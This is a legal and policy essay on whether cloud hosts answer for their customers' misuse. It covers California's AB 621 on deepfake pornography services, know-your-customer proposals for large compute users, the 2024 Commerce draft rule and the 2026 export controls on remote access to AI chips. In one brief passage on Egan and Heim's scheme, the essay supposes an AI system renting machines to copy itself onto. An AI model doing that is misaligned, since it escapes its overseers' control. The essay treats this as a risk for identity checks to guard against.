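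The law treats the operator of a deepfake pornography service as creating and intentionally disclosing the pictures. It also presumes the operator knew that the person depicted had not consented, unless the operator produces that person's express written consent. Terms of use that forbid nonconsensual pictures are not a defence.

For a company that supplies such a service, the process starts with a complaint. Only a person shown in the material or a public prosecutor can send one, so a rival business or a campaign group cannot start the clock. The complainant has to provide "evidence sufficient to demonstrate" that the company's services enable the continuing operation of a deepfake pornography service that is breaking the law. If the company prominently displays a customer service email address or another reporting channel on its website, the complainant must use it. The complaint has to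 include:

- the name of the deepfake pornography service
- a general description of what the company supplies to it
- the complainant's contact information

The company then has 30 days to take "all necessary steps" to stop providing the services. A court can extend the period only to allow for a law enforcement investigation or operation. If the company is still providing the services when the period ends, the law presumes that it has knowingly facilitated or recklessly aided the abuse. The Assembly's analysis describes this presumption as rebuttable. A host might rebut it by showing that it investigated properly and had good reason to think the complaint was false.

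Legislators added much of this procedure in September 2025. The July version had allowed complainants to use a customer service email, while the final version requires the displayed channel and lists what the complaint must contain. TechNet, a technology trade association, had warned that an anonymous call to a customer service line might count as notice. The amendments largely fix that problem, although they protect a company less if it displays no reporting channel.

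A person who proves harm can recover the defendant's gains from the material, plus either her actual losses, including emotional distress, or statutory damages. Statutory damages range from $1,500 to $50,000 for each work, and up to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice. Malice includes knowing the probable consequences and deliberately failing to avoid them, so a host that reads convincing evidence and keeps the customer's account open for the revenue risks the higher figure. Courts can also award punitive damages and legal fees. A prosecutor can seek $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 with malice, without proving that anyone was harmed. The statute does not specify how to count a host's violations, and the penalties could become very large if every picture counts separately.

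### Marlpit as a photo editor and as an undressing site

Most of Marlpit's users want a better headshot, so making nudes is not its primary purpose. The classmate therefore would not get the presumption even if she sent its host a perfect complaint and waited 30 days. She could still try to prove knowing facilitation or reckless aiding in the ordinary way, with her complaint as evidence of what the host knew. But she would have to prove that someone disclosed the picture to the public, which may be impossible if the end user kept it on his phone.

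A lawyer who represents victims of sexual deepfakes described this difficulty to CalMatters (2026). One of his clients, a nanny, alleges that her employer used her Instagram photographs to make sexual images of her, which she found on his iPad. Because he had not distributed them, the lawyer had to rely on claims such as negligence and emotional distress.

If Marlpit renames itself, advertises a button for undressing women and earns nearly all its money from that button, it becomes a deepfake pornography service. If the classmate then sends her evidence to the host on 1 March, the host has until 31 March to stop supplying Marlpit. The law treats Marlpit as disclosing the pictures it makes, so on a literal reading the host could be liable even if the end user is not liable because he or she showed the picture to nobody.

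The classmate would first have to find the host, and AB 621 gives her no power to demand its name. Marlpit also rents through a reseller. The host could tell the reseller to remove Marlpit, but if the reseller refused, "all necessary steps" might include cutting off the reseller and all its other customers.

Most real disputes will fall between the two versions of Marlpit. Suppose nudes make up 30% of its pictures but bring in 80% of its revenue, and its homepage mentions only headshots. The statute leaves open whether purpose depends on output, income or advertising. A host would have to decide within 30 days, probably without access to Marlpit's accounts.

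### Removing an item and ending a service

Copyright law calls for a host to remove only the photographer's portrait from the website, while AB 621 calls for it to stop serving the whole business. In the Take It Down Act of May 2025, Congress also chose removal of individual items for intimate images, both real pictures and AI fakes.

| | Copyright takedown | Take It Down Act | AB 621 |
|---|---|---|---|
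| Who can complain | Copyright owner or agent | Person shown or a representative | Person shown or a public prosecutor |
| What the company must do | Remove the item | Remove the picture and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies | Stop serving the business |
| Time allowed | "Expeditiously" | 48 hours | 30 days |
| Procedure for putting it back | Counter-notice | None | None |

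The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish such pictures without consent. Since May 2026 it has also required "covered platforms" to run a removal process, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces that requirement. Covered platforms are mainly public websites and apps that provide a forum for users' content, and services that regularly publish or host nonconsensual intimate pictures. Internet access providers and email services are exempt. A company that only rents GPUs is not a forum and ordinarily publishes nothing, so it probably falls outside the Act. The Act helps the classmate if someone posts her picture on a social network, but it does not require anyone to stop Marlpit from making another.

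California has also used item-by-item removal for companies that display pictures. Its AB 1705 covers pornography sites that accept uploads, and Silverstein (2026), in *California AB 1705*, advises operators to be ready by 1 January 2027. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Pornographic internet websites* (2026), the bill as introduced gave a site 48 hours after a complaint to remove an item, and did not count a service as a website merely because it provided cloud storage.

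Ending service suits a host that rents out raw machines better than removing content does, because closing the account may be the only step it can take. Removing one picture would also achieve little when the service can generate a replacement in seconds.

But a mistake does much more harm. A wrong copyright notice might take a portrait offline for a few weeks, while a wrong complaint under AB 621 could close a company. The primary-purpose test limits the damage, because an undressing site should have little else to lose. But the definition also covers a service that mostly makes sexual pictures of adults who have signed consent forms, so one unlawful picture could lead its host to shut down all of that lawful business.

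### Whether Section 230 displaces the law

By its own terms, AB 621 does not apply to conduct that Section 230 protects. A host can therefore argue that Section 230 protects renting machines to Marlpit, without having to ask a court to strike down the statute.

The host's argument starts with *Zeran*, in which Section 230 protected a service that left material online after a complaint. AB 621 also allows damages for the disclosure of pictures. A host could argue that such a claim, whatever its label, holds it liable for publishing what someone else made.

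The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of AB 621 collects the best authorities against Section 230 immunity. In *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019), the Ninth Circuit let a city forbid rental websites to complete bookings for unregistered homes. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), it let a woman sue a networking site for failing to warn her about two users who had posed as talent scouts and raped her. In 2022, a federal trial court in California let claims proceed over payment processing for allegedly illegal casino apps. Each case concerned conduct by the company other than publishing. The committee concludes that Section 230 probably does not protect nudification sites, and that courts will have to decide case by case whether it protects the companies that serve them.

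Renting GPUs looks more like processing a booking than publishing an article, so the classmate has a better argument against a GPU host than against a company that stores and serves Marlpit's web pages. The legislative record helps her less. The California Assembly names hosting providers among the bill's targets, but in discussing Section 230 it describes the bill as applying to those who "materially contribute to the abuse, rather than merely hosting it", which a host's lawyers would certainly quote.

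### How prosecutors used it in 2026

The first prominent use of the law was against an AI developer. On 16 January 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ordered xAI to stop creating sexual deepfakes with Grok or facilitating their creation. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) cites the section of the Civil Code that AB 621 amended. But xAI built the model and runs the service, and Grok is a general chatbot, so the dispute does little to show how the law would apply to a host that receives a complaint about a customer.

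Chiu's letters to Apple and Google in July came closer. He named 13 apps in their stores and gave the companies 28 days to respond. According to Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026), he tried to avoid Section 230 by focusing on payments, since both companies take a share of in-app purchases. A cloud host that charges by the hour takes no such share, although its income from Marlpit would still rise with use.

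The apps' primary purpose is also open to question. 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps* reports that most presented themselves as face-swapping tools, and users found the sexual features only after opening them. Apple removed three of the eight apps at issue in its store and warned the developers of four others. Google said it had already deleted hundreds of apps with nudification features, according to Malwarebytes. Both companies' rules already prohibited such apps, so the removals do not show that either company accepted Chiu's reading of AB 621.

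In September Chiu also wrote to Meta about advertisements for similar apps. There is no sign that he or any other prosecutor has used AB 621 against a cloud host, or that a court has ruled on the 30-day presumption. In December, Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, was still urging state attorneys general to take legal action against the app stores. Sherman, campaign director of the advocacy group UltraViolet Action, cites a *Wired* investigation that found a network of more than 400 apps that could produce deepfakes.

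### Bans on the tool, and orders from regulators

A legislature can ban the undressing service itself and leave the host out of it. Minnesota's ban, in force since 1 August 2026, carries fines of $500,000 for the companies behind the apps and websites, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). xAI sued with the support of the US Justice Department. A federal judge refused in September to suspend the law, partly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The case continues. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) objects that the law is not narrowly tailored, an important test when a statute restricts speech.

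The European Union's ban on nudification apps, an amendment to its AI Act, began to apply on 2 December 2026. The Act's prohibitions apply to companies that place an AI system on the market, put it into service or use it. On an ordinary reading, that excludes a host that rents raw machines to Marlpit but includes one that offers its own undressing model as a managed service.

The ban may still indirectly affect a host that provides only raw machines. The AI Act leaves in place the Digital Services Act's exemptions and their condition that a host act on adequate notices. Because undressing apps are now banned outright, a host will find it harder to claim that it could not recognise the illegality without detailed legal work, though losing the exemption would not by itself make it liable.

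Britain and Australia put a public authority between the complaint and the host. Britain's Online Safety Act places its main duties on services that carry users' content, search engines and pornography publishers, not on companies that rent out computing. But the regulator, Ofcom, can ask a court to order businesses to stop supporting a non-compliant service or to block access to it. In Australia, the eSafety Commissioner can order a hosting company to stop hosting an intimate image, normally within 24 hours. That power applies to a specific image, so it would not by itself require Marlpit's host to end the contract.

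### False complaints and the missing counter-notice

AB 621 has fewer safeguards against a false complaint than copyright law does. The complainant does not have to swear to anything, and the statute contains no specific penalty for lying. The host need not tell Marlpit about the complaint, hear its reply or restore its service if the complaint proves wrong. Marlpit could sue for breach of contract, but cloud contracts commonly let the host suspend a customer, and Section 230 gives the host a defence if it acted in good faith.

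Supporters can point out that only some parties may complain and that they must provide evidence, so a bare accusation does not create the presumption. A host that keeps an innocent customer has done nothing unlawful. Thirty days also gives the host enough time to ask Marlpit for an explanation, which 48 hours often would not.

The host's incentives weaken that reply. Suppose it makes $6,000 a year from Marlpit and expects a single $25,000 penalty if it wrongly keeps the account. Closing the account is cheaper if the host thinks the complaint has more than a 24% chance of being right. So it would drop a customer it considers probably innocent, and legal fees or damages would lower the threshold further. How often this happens depends on how many complaints are wrong, and the best available evidence on that is the record of copyright takedown.

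A counter-notice would help, but it is hard to design for this kind of complaint. Marlpit's best defence would be a signed consent form, which it can't find without knowing who complained. AB 621 lets the host use the complainant's contact information only to seek further information about her report. This protects a teenager from the people who digitally undressed her, but it also makes it hard for an honest business to respond. A legislature could instead let an independent reviewer check the complaint against the consent records without giving Marlpit her name.

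TechNet objects more broadly that "a person that provides a service" could include electric utilities, data centres, landlords and perhaps cleaning contractors. The statute exempts internet access providers only for carrying traffic. Supporters can answer that a utility is unlikely to receive convincing evidence about one website, but the wording could still cover one that did. A list of covered services would solve the problem more reliably.

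The association also objects that a supplier could owe as much as the operator for harm the operator caused. It proposed letting victims sue the deepfake service but allowing only public prosecutors to act against its suppliers. Prosecutors would then screen out weak complaints, so hosts would not have to fear them. But the classmate could not get damages from the host, and the host could ignore her letter if her local prosecutor was busy.

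## The view that a host should identify its customers and report large uses of compute

AB 621 affects a host only after somebody notices the harm, finds the host and writes to it. Supporters of know-your-customer (KYC) rules want hosts to act earlier, when a customer opens an account or orders an unusually large amount of computing. The host would verify the customer's identity, keep records and tell the government about certain uses.

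### Why some authors want duties that come before harm

Damages are a poor remedy when the harm is too large for anyone to pay for, or when the wrongdoer, such as a foreign military laboratory, is largely beyond the reach of a court. Egan and Heim worry about AI that could help an amateur design a biological weapon, run automated cyberattacks or strengthen a hostile army.

Governments also know little about what AI developers are doing. Heim and colleagues point out that the most advanced development happens inside private companies, and that officials depend largely on what those companies choose to report. A cloud host can give officials another source of information, because it knows how much computing it sold and to whom.

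Evidence can also disappear. The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) describes foreign hackers who rent American servers, use them for theft or espionage and quickly move to new ones. If the host never recorded who rented the first server, it will have no name to hand over under a later court order. Holding someone liable after harm may therefore depend on records kept before it. The same is true of Marlpit if its owners use a privacy service to hide their identities.

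The disadvantage of a duty that applies before any harm occurs is that it burdens every host and customer it covers, including the great majority who do no harm, so it matters a great deal whom it covers.

### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim would apply know-your-customer (KYC) rules only to very large users. They define a compute provider as any entity that gives others access to computing power and infrastructure. Most such providers are cloud hosts, but Egan and Heim leave open whether to include hardware suppliers and technology companies that train models in their own data centres.

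The threshold is a total number of calculations, or floating-point operations. Hosts bill by the hour for each chip, so they can convert their invoices into operations without looking at a customer's data. If the government set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and one chip could perform 10¹⁵ a second, a customer would reach it after about 28 million chip-hours. That would take a developer with 20,000 chips 58 days, and it would take Marlpit, running eight chips continuously, almost 400 years. Chips seldom run at full speed, so this method gives the maximum number of operations a customer could have performed.

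Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount of compute used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have reached it. The government would review the threshold regularly, since better algorithms might make a smaller training run just as dangerous, and better defences might make a larger one acceptable. Hosts would set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off a customer who reached it without passing the checks. Egan and Heim expect few customers to reach it unexpectedly, because most use either far less compute or far more, and orders of this size usually go through a sales team.

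For a customer above the threshold, the host would collect:

- the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number, directors and board members
- the names, birth details, nationalities, home addresses and government identification numbers of its key staff and beneficial owners, meaning the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it
- a general description of what the computing is for, and details of anyone to whom the customer sublets it

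The host would check these details against government registries and watch for changes. If a customer said it was running a finished model but its usage looked like training, the host would ask why. It would also keep a record of each large customer it supplied or refused. In a footnote, Egan and Heim add that confirming a customer is a real legal entity could stop an AI system from renting machines to copy itself onto.

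Hosts would not report every large customer. The government would define "high-risk" profiles, and hosts would report the customers who matched. Possible factors include:

- a place on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled technology
- strong links to a country of concern
- money from an unclear source
- a request for much more computing than today's leading models typically use

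One suggested sign of a link to a country of concern is that a director or senior manager is affiliated with a research institution there. Many ordinary scientists have such affiliations, so hosts would need to know how much weight to give this sign.

A new unit in the Department of Commerce would set the threshold with advice from industry, inspect hosts and impose penalties. It could also order a host to pause or end service to a customer that broke the rules. Egan and Heim recommend a separate ban on supplying, without a licence, computing above the threshold to organisations on the Entity List. They also want other countries to adopt matching rules, coordinated by an international body like the one that sets standards against money laundering.

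### Four roles for a host

Heim and colleagues, whose authors include Egan, gave hosts a wider job in their 2024 paper. They describe four roles:

| Role | What the host does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects customers' models and data from theft and attack | It stops a thief from copying a model's weights, the internal values learned in training |
| Record keeper | Keeps basic information about customers and their use of computing | After an AI system causes a financial loss, its records help investigators trace who built and deployed the system |
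| Verifier | Checks what customers say about themselves and their work | A developer says it trained several small models rather than one large one, and the host compares this with its usage |
| Enforcer | Limits or ends access for customers who break the rules | It withholds chips for a large training run until the developer proves that it has notified the government |

A host that keeps records mostly stores information it already needs for billing. To verify customers' claims, it has to investigate and may ask a customer to explain itself, as a bank does with a strange payment. How well it could do this depends on what it can observe.

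Heim and colleagues treat reporting to the government as a separate matter. A host might keep its records private until an agency obtained a warrant, and volunteer a report only for something like a very large training run. They also separate verification from enforcement. A regulator might order a host to cut off a customer because of intelligence the host never had, or might impose a fine rather than a cut-off for a violation the host found. A host could also slow a customer's work or reduce the number of chips available to that customer during an investigation.

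The plan covers companies that own their data centres, because otherwise a developer could avoid oversight by calling its training runs internal. But such a company would be verifying itself, and it has little reason to look hard for violations. An outside inspector would have to do more of the checking in these cases.

### Two executive orders

The first American attempt to make cloud hosts identify their customers addressed foreign hacking rather than AI training. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended. In a letter to Congress, the White House (2021) described it as a further step under an existing national emergency over cyberattacks. The order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud hosts to verify foreign customers' identities and keep records about them. It also allowed the department to restrict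 accounts linked to foreign hackers. Commerce asked for advice that September and received 21 comments, but did not propose a rule for more than two years.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, added a requirement to report AI training. The White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023) described the order as a further step under the same emergency. Hosts would have to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. They would also have to make their foreign resellers verify customers. Until Commerce set technical conditions, the order used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a minimum size for the computing cluster.

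Both orders relied on emergency powers against foreign threats, so they concerned foreign customers. An American developer could train the same model on the same machines without its host having to report anything. Heim and colleagues wanted to close this gap by having hosts record and check domestic customers above the threshold too.

### The draft rule of January 2024

The Department of Commerce published its draft rule on 29 January 2024. The draft, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, combined identity checks for foreign customers of any size with reports on large training runs.

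The identity checks applied to every American company that offered IaaS, including resellers. Commerce interpreted IaaS broadly enough to include free trials, content delivery networks and proxy services, which pass on a user's internet traffic. The rule would have covered even a foreign student renting one small server, who would have fallen below Egan and Heim's threshold.

Each host would have needed a written customer identification programme. The host would first determine whether a prospective customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, a category that includes American citizens, permanent residents and companies. If they were, the rule required nothing more. For anyone else, the host would have to obtain, before opening the account:

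- a name and address, and the places from which the customer would use the service
- the means and source of payment
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses used to reach or manage the account

The host would then verify the customer's identity, using documents or other methods, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. The host's programme would have to specify when it would refuse, restrict or close an account it could not verify. The host would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, and would certify its programme to Commerce every year.

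If Marlpit were an American company owned entirely by Americans, its reseller would only have to establish its nationality and ownership. If an investor in Belize owned 30% of the company, the reseller would also have to verify her identity.

Commerce could exempt a host that ran a good programme for detecting abuse, which might include sharing information with other hosts and helping the police. An exempt host would still have had to report training runs.

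A host would also have had to make sure that each of its foreign resellers had an identification programme, and to send Commerce a copy within ten days of a request. If the host knew that a reseller had failed to fix a problem, it would have had 30 days to end the relationship. This would have mattered to customers that, like Marlpit, rent through a reseller.

The training reports covered any transaction with a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The host would have 15 days to report the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the dates of the training run and the type of chip. It would also report any security breaches in the previous four years and describe how the customer protected the model's weights. The rule also covered an American company that invested in a foreign developer by giving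 it computing credits, if the company had reason to believe the developer would use them to train such a model.

A host had to report only what it knew, but "knowledge" included awareness that something was highly probable. Commerce could infer that awareness if a host deliberately avoided the facts, so refusing to read a customer's technical plans would have been a poor defence.

The maximum civil penalty was the greater of $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. A host that failed to report a $50 million training contract could therefore have owed $100 million. Wilful violations were crimes, punishable by fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

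### What happened to the draft, and other proposals

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which is responsible for the draft, accepted comments until 29 April 2024. It does not appear to have finalised the rule or formally withdrawn it since. Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the proposal, *Executive order for infrastructure as a service (IaaS) providers*, ends with the close of the comment period.

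Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, but left his own earlier order, Executive Order 13984, in place. In March 2026 the White House extended the cyber emergency for another year. The extension notice lists both orders and marks only Executive Order 14110 as revoked.

The Commerce Department could still require hosts to check customers' identities under the 2021 order, but the 2023 order that called for reports on AI training is no longer in force. It is less clear whether the department could make hosts police foreign resellers, because the 2021 order mentions customers who sublease computing but only the 2023 order expressly required hosts to police those resellers.

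California nearly enacted a law that included domestic customers. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have made operators of large computing clusters identify customers who rented enough computing to train a model covered by the bill. Operators would also have had to ask about the customer's purpose and be able to shut down the machines it rented. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. SB 53, the frontier AI law he signed a year later, places its main duties on large developers and has no similar rule for hosts.

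The EU's AI Act also puts the reporting duty on the developer. A company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations must notify the European Commission, but the Act does not require a matching report from its cloud host. Heim and colleagues note that European data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must already report their energy performance regularly.

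A July 2023 bill in Congress would have prohibited support for the remote use of export-controlled chips by users in China or Macau. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban because they thought Chinese customers would build or find alternatives, and the United States would lose both their business and its ability to see what they were doing. Export licensing now covers some remote access, which gives hosts another reason to find out who their customers are.

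Microsoft was an early supporter among AI companies, calling for KYC rules in May 2023, before Egan and Heim published their scheme. Its support deserves some weight because it would have to comply with the rules, but a company that large can also afford a compliance department more easily than a small competitor can.

### Objections to the draft, and the replies

Few critics of the draft rejected its aim. Even the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), whose members include global cloud companies, acknowledged the draft's security purpose. Critics objected mainly to its scope and design.

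The i2Coalition (2024), a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the draft covered everyday products such as cloud storage and blogging platforms. It also argued that the supposedly minimum checks went far beyond the 2021 order and were more burdensome than Commerce admitted. Heim and colleagues, who favour customer checks, also warned that some of the measures proposed at the time might be too broad and conflict with confidentiality. Commerce had chosen a broad definition because foreign hackers can use many kinds of rented service. That reasoning makes sense for hacking, which may need only one cheap server, but it doesn't explain why a programme concerned with large AI models should cover blogging platforms.

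Commerce responded to privacy concerns by pointing to limits on who could see the records. It had also dropped the idea of verifying national identification numbers, which it considered unduly burdensome. Egan and Heim have a stronger response, because their scheme would cover only a few companies and the host would not need to read those companies' code or data. Commerce could not make the same argument, because its draft covered individuals with small accounts. Americans would also have had to give up some information, since a host cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them.

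Checking customers would cost small hosts more per customer than large ones, because part of the cost is fixed. The Commerce Department estimates that a company would spend about $11,000 on reading the rule and designing a programme. Checking new customers and updating the programme would then cost between $9,000 and $79,000 a year, with each check taking around 20 minutes and costing $39. Most hosts could afford this, but a reseller with 100 new foreign customers a year would pay about $88 for each, including the annual update. A reseller with 1,000 would pay about $44 for each if its update cost the same.

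Commerce offered some relief by letting resellers adopt the original host's programme. It may still have underestimated the cost, because it assumed that each company would open no more than 1,000 new accounts subject to the rule each year. A host that signed up 100,000 foreign customers through a web page would spend $3.9 million on checks alone, unless it automated them. Egan and Heim's proposal would avoid most of this expense by exempting everyone below their threshold, and a customer spending tens of millions of dollars can easily supply a list of directors.

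Commenters had warned since 2021 that foreign customers might move to hosts outside the United States. Egan and Heim accept that this could happen if the United States acted alone, especially with customers who value privacy highly. They answer that American companies own most of the world's large data centres, and that the US government could use its control over chip exports to persuade other countries to adopt similar rules. Persuading them would take years, and a government that wanted to attract data centres might prefer to keep its rules loose.

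Commerce accepted that the 2021 order did not cover foreign subsidiaries of American hosts. Under the draft, a customer in Paris might therefore also have avoided the checks by signing with an American host's European subsidiary, unless that subsidiary counted as a foreign reseller of its parent's services.

The definition of a reportable AI model was also vague. It covered models that met the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model", or other "technical parameters of concern", and whose capabilities could help with cyberattacks. The listed examples included writing disinformation and deceiving people into giving up information, which almost any capable language model could do. Commerce said it would publish binding technical conditions, possibly including an amount of computing, and update them as the technology changed. These would have given hosts a usable test, but Commerce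 had not set them when it asked for comments, so companies had to assess a reporting duty without knowing how many of their customers it would affect.

Another doubt was whether checks would catch the people they were meant for. The Washington think tank ITIF, in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), gave the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group that used valid accounts and stayed inside some victims' systems for at least five years. An identity check on new customers does little against an intruder who takes over an account that has already passed. It could still deter less careful attackers, and the required log of internet addresses might help investigators afterwards.

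### When a customer passes the checks and does harm

Suppose the draft had become law and Marlpit's owner, who lives in Belize, rented GPUs directly from an American host. The host verifies her identity, records how she pays and opens the account. Later, someone uses Marlpit to make a nude picture of his classmate. The host has still complied, because it had to identify Marlpit's owner, not prevent misuse by her users. If the host had skipped the check, it would have broken the rule even if Marlpit had produced only headshots and nobody had been hurt.

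A rule that hosts must identify their customers and report large uses of compute makes their obligations more predictable than shared liability would. A host knows in advance what it must do and roughly what that will cost, and it has less reason to turn away a customer merely because the business carries some risk. But once the host has completed the paperwork, the rule gives it little reason to care what most customers do.

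The draft contained no safe harbour against private lawsuits, so the host could have complied and still been sued. A more thorough check could even help a claimant. The draft did not require hosts to ask ordinary customers about their purpose, but Egan and Heim's scheme includes that question for large ones. If a legislature required it for every customer and Marlpit's owner answered "undressing app", the host would know from the first day what it was supplying. Under *Cox*, that knowledge would not establish contributory copyright infringement, but it could be strong evidence under AB 621 that the host had knowingly facilitated abuse.

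A legislature could protect hosts from damages if they carried out the checks and did not ignore a specific warning. That would reward careful checking, but the classmate might lose the only defendant able to pay her. The host's records could at least help her find Marlpit's owner. Under the draft, those records were mainly for law enforcement and access for anyone else was restricted, so she would probably have needed a court order to see them.

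## Export rules that already make data centres answer for their AI customers

The draft cloud rule of 2024 would have required hosts to identify their foreign customers, but the Commerce Department does not appear to have finished it. The department's export controls on chips now serve part of the same purpose. Since 19 November 2026, a company that sells advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre may need a US licence because of who the data centre's customers are. The data centre may need its own licence if it later takes on customers who would trigger this requirement.

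### Why renting a chip did not count as exporting it

Suppose an AI developer in Shenzhen wants to use 2,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The United States has controlled exports of advanced chips since October 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), so Nvidia would need a licence to ship them to Shenzhen. It would also need one to ship them to the developer's subsidiary in Malaysia. Since November 2023, according to the Bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the licence requirement has applied to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", a list of countries under a US arms embargo that includes China, even when the chips are going to another country.

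But a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them to the developer over the internet, and until November 2026 the rental needed no licence. The law firm Wiley traces this to an advisory opinion of January 2009 in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export rules for the Commerce Department, concluded in that opinion that the rules did not cover supplying computing capacity through a cloud, and it repeated that view in 2014. In its view, a company exported something if it sent hardware abroad or let somebody there obtain software or controlled technology. Letting a foreign user run a program on an American server was not an export if the user could not download the program.

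The distinction between owning chips and renting them is hard to defend for AI training, because a developer in Shenzhen can train its model either way. Renting does leave the United States with more influence, since a host can still cut the developer off.

### Two earlier rules and a bill

The Biden administration addressed remote users in its last week. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, revised the chip controls and added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. It also warned IaaS providers that a foreign customer who trained such a model on their machines might send the weights abroad without a licence. A provider that ignored signs of this could share responsibility for the violation. Hosts would therefore have had to consider what their customers were producing as well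 as who they were.

The warning had little time to change anything, because in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, amid protests from industry and allied governments, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The November 2026 rule removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the classification for model weights. The older requirement based on a company's headquarters stayed in force throughout, as *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) notes.

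In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider some chip exports from the United States to China and Macau case by case. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) requires the applicant to certify that the chips fall below certain performance limits and that the United States has enough of them to keep the export from delaying American orders. According to the law firm Pillsbury, shipments to China and Macau also cannot exceed half of what the seller ships for use in the United States.

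Other conditions concern remote users of the chips. The company receiving the chips must have know-your-customer procedures that prevent unauthorised remote access, and the applicant must identify certain remote users. A data centre in China that wants these chips therefore has to screen its own customers to satisfy the US government. The same Federal Register notice is stricter about Chinese companies' operations in other countries, for which the department still presumes it will refuse a licence.

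Neither rule dealt with the rental in Malaysia. The Remote Access Security Act would deal with it directly, by letting the Commerce Department control remote access as well as exports. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location. The item could be anywhere, including the United States, but the bill would cover only uses that may pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. The November rule instead attaches the licence requirement to the chips.

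### What the November 2026 rule requires

The government issued the new controls as an interim final rule, which takes effect at once while officials collect comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. The main addition is section 744.24 of the export regulations. As the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains, it applies to anyone who exports advanced AI chips, sends them from one foreign country to another or transfers them within a foreign country. That person needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips are for a data centre that will provide:

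- direct or indirect access to its computing power
- in a "significant" volume, which means more than 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP)
- to or for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country

The 2,000 H100s in Malaysia are well above the limit, so if Nvidia knew about the developer in Shenzhen, it would now need a licence to sell them to the Malaysian company. The government will decide such applications case by case.

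Nvidia would probably need a licence for that sale anyway. A separate part of the rule requires one for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this second requirement if the seller files certain reports.

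Under section 744.24, whether a customer counts as Chinese depends on its headquarters and its parent company, not its founders' nationality. A start-up founded by Chinese citizens does not count if it really is headquartered in Singapore and has no Chinese parent, but the Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company does. The host has to find out which it is dealing with, and the Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on indirect ownership or control. The rule still applies when a customer uses a go-between. If a data centre rents to a reseller in Dubai that rents to a developer in Shenzhen, the developer has indirect access. If a Singapore company uses the data centre to train a model on the developer's behalf, the data centre is supplying computing for the developer.

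Two sites can also count as one. Morrison Foerster describes "linked data centres" as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. If a host supplies the developer with 500 H100s at one site and 400 at another, neither site reaches the limit alone, but together they exceed it. Large cloud companies routinely connect their sites this way, so they may have to count more of their business towards the limit than they expect.

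A host must keep checking its customers. Suppose the Malaysian company bought its chips to serve local banks and, two years later, wants to rent 1,000 of them to the developer in Shenzhen. The chips would stay in the same racks, but export law treats a change in an item's use abroad as a transfer, so the company would need a licence before the new service begins. It would need one even if it had bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. Building the chips into a foreign-made server would not remove the requirement. Export rules often disregard a small share of American content in a foreign product, but Morrison Foerster notes that companies cannot rely on that exemption here.

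Data centres that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions", an unusual sanction for breaking a licence requirement. The government may have chosen to threaten hosts' supply of future chips because it is difficult to identify a new export or transfer that needs a licence when the existing chips arrived years ago and their use has not changed. Hosts must hold the licence by the deadline, so they also depend on how quickly officials decide.

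### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

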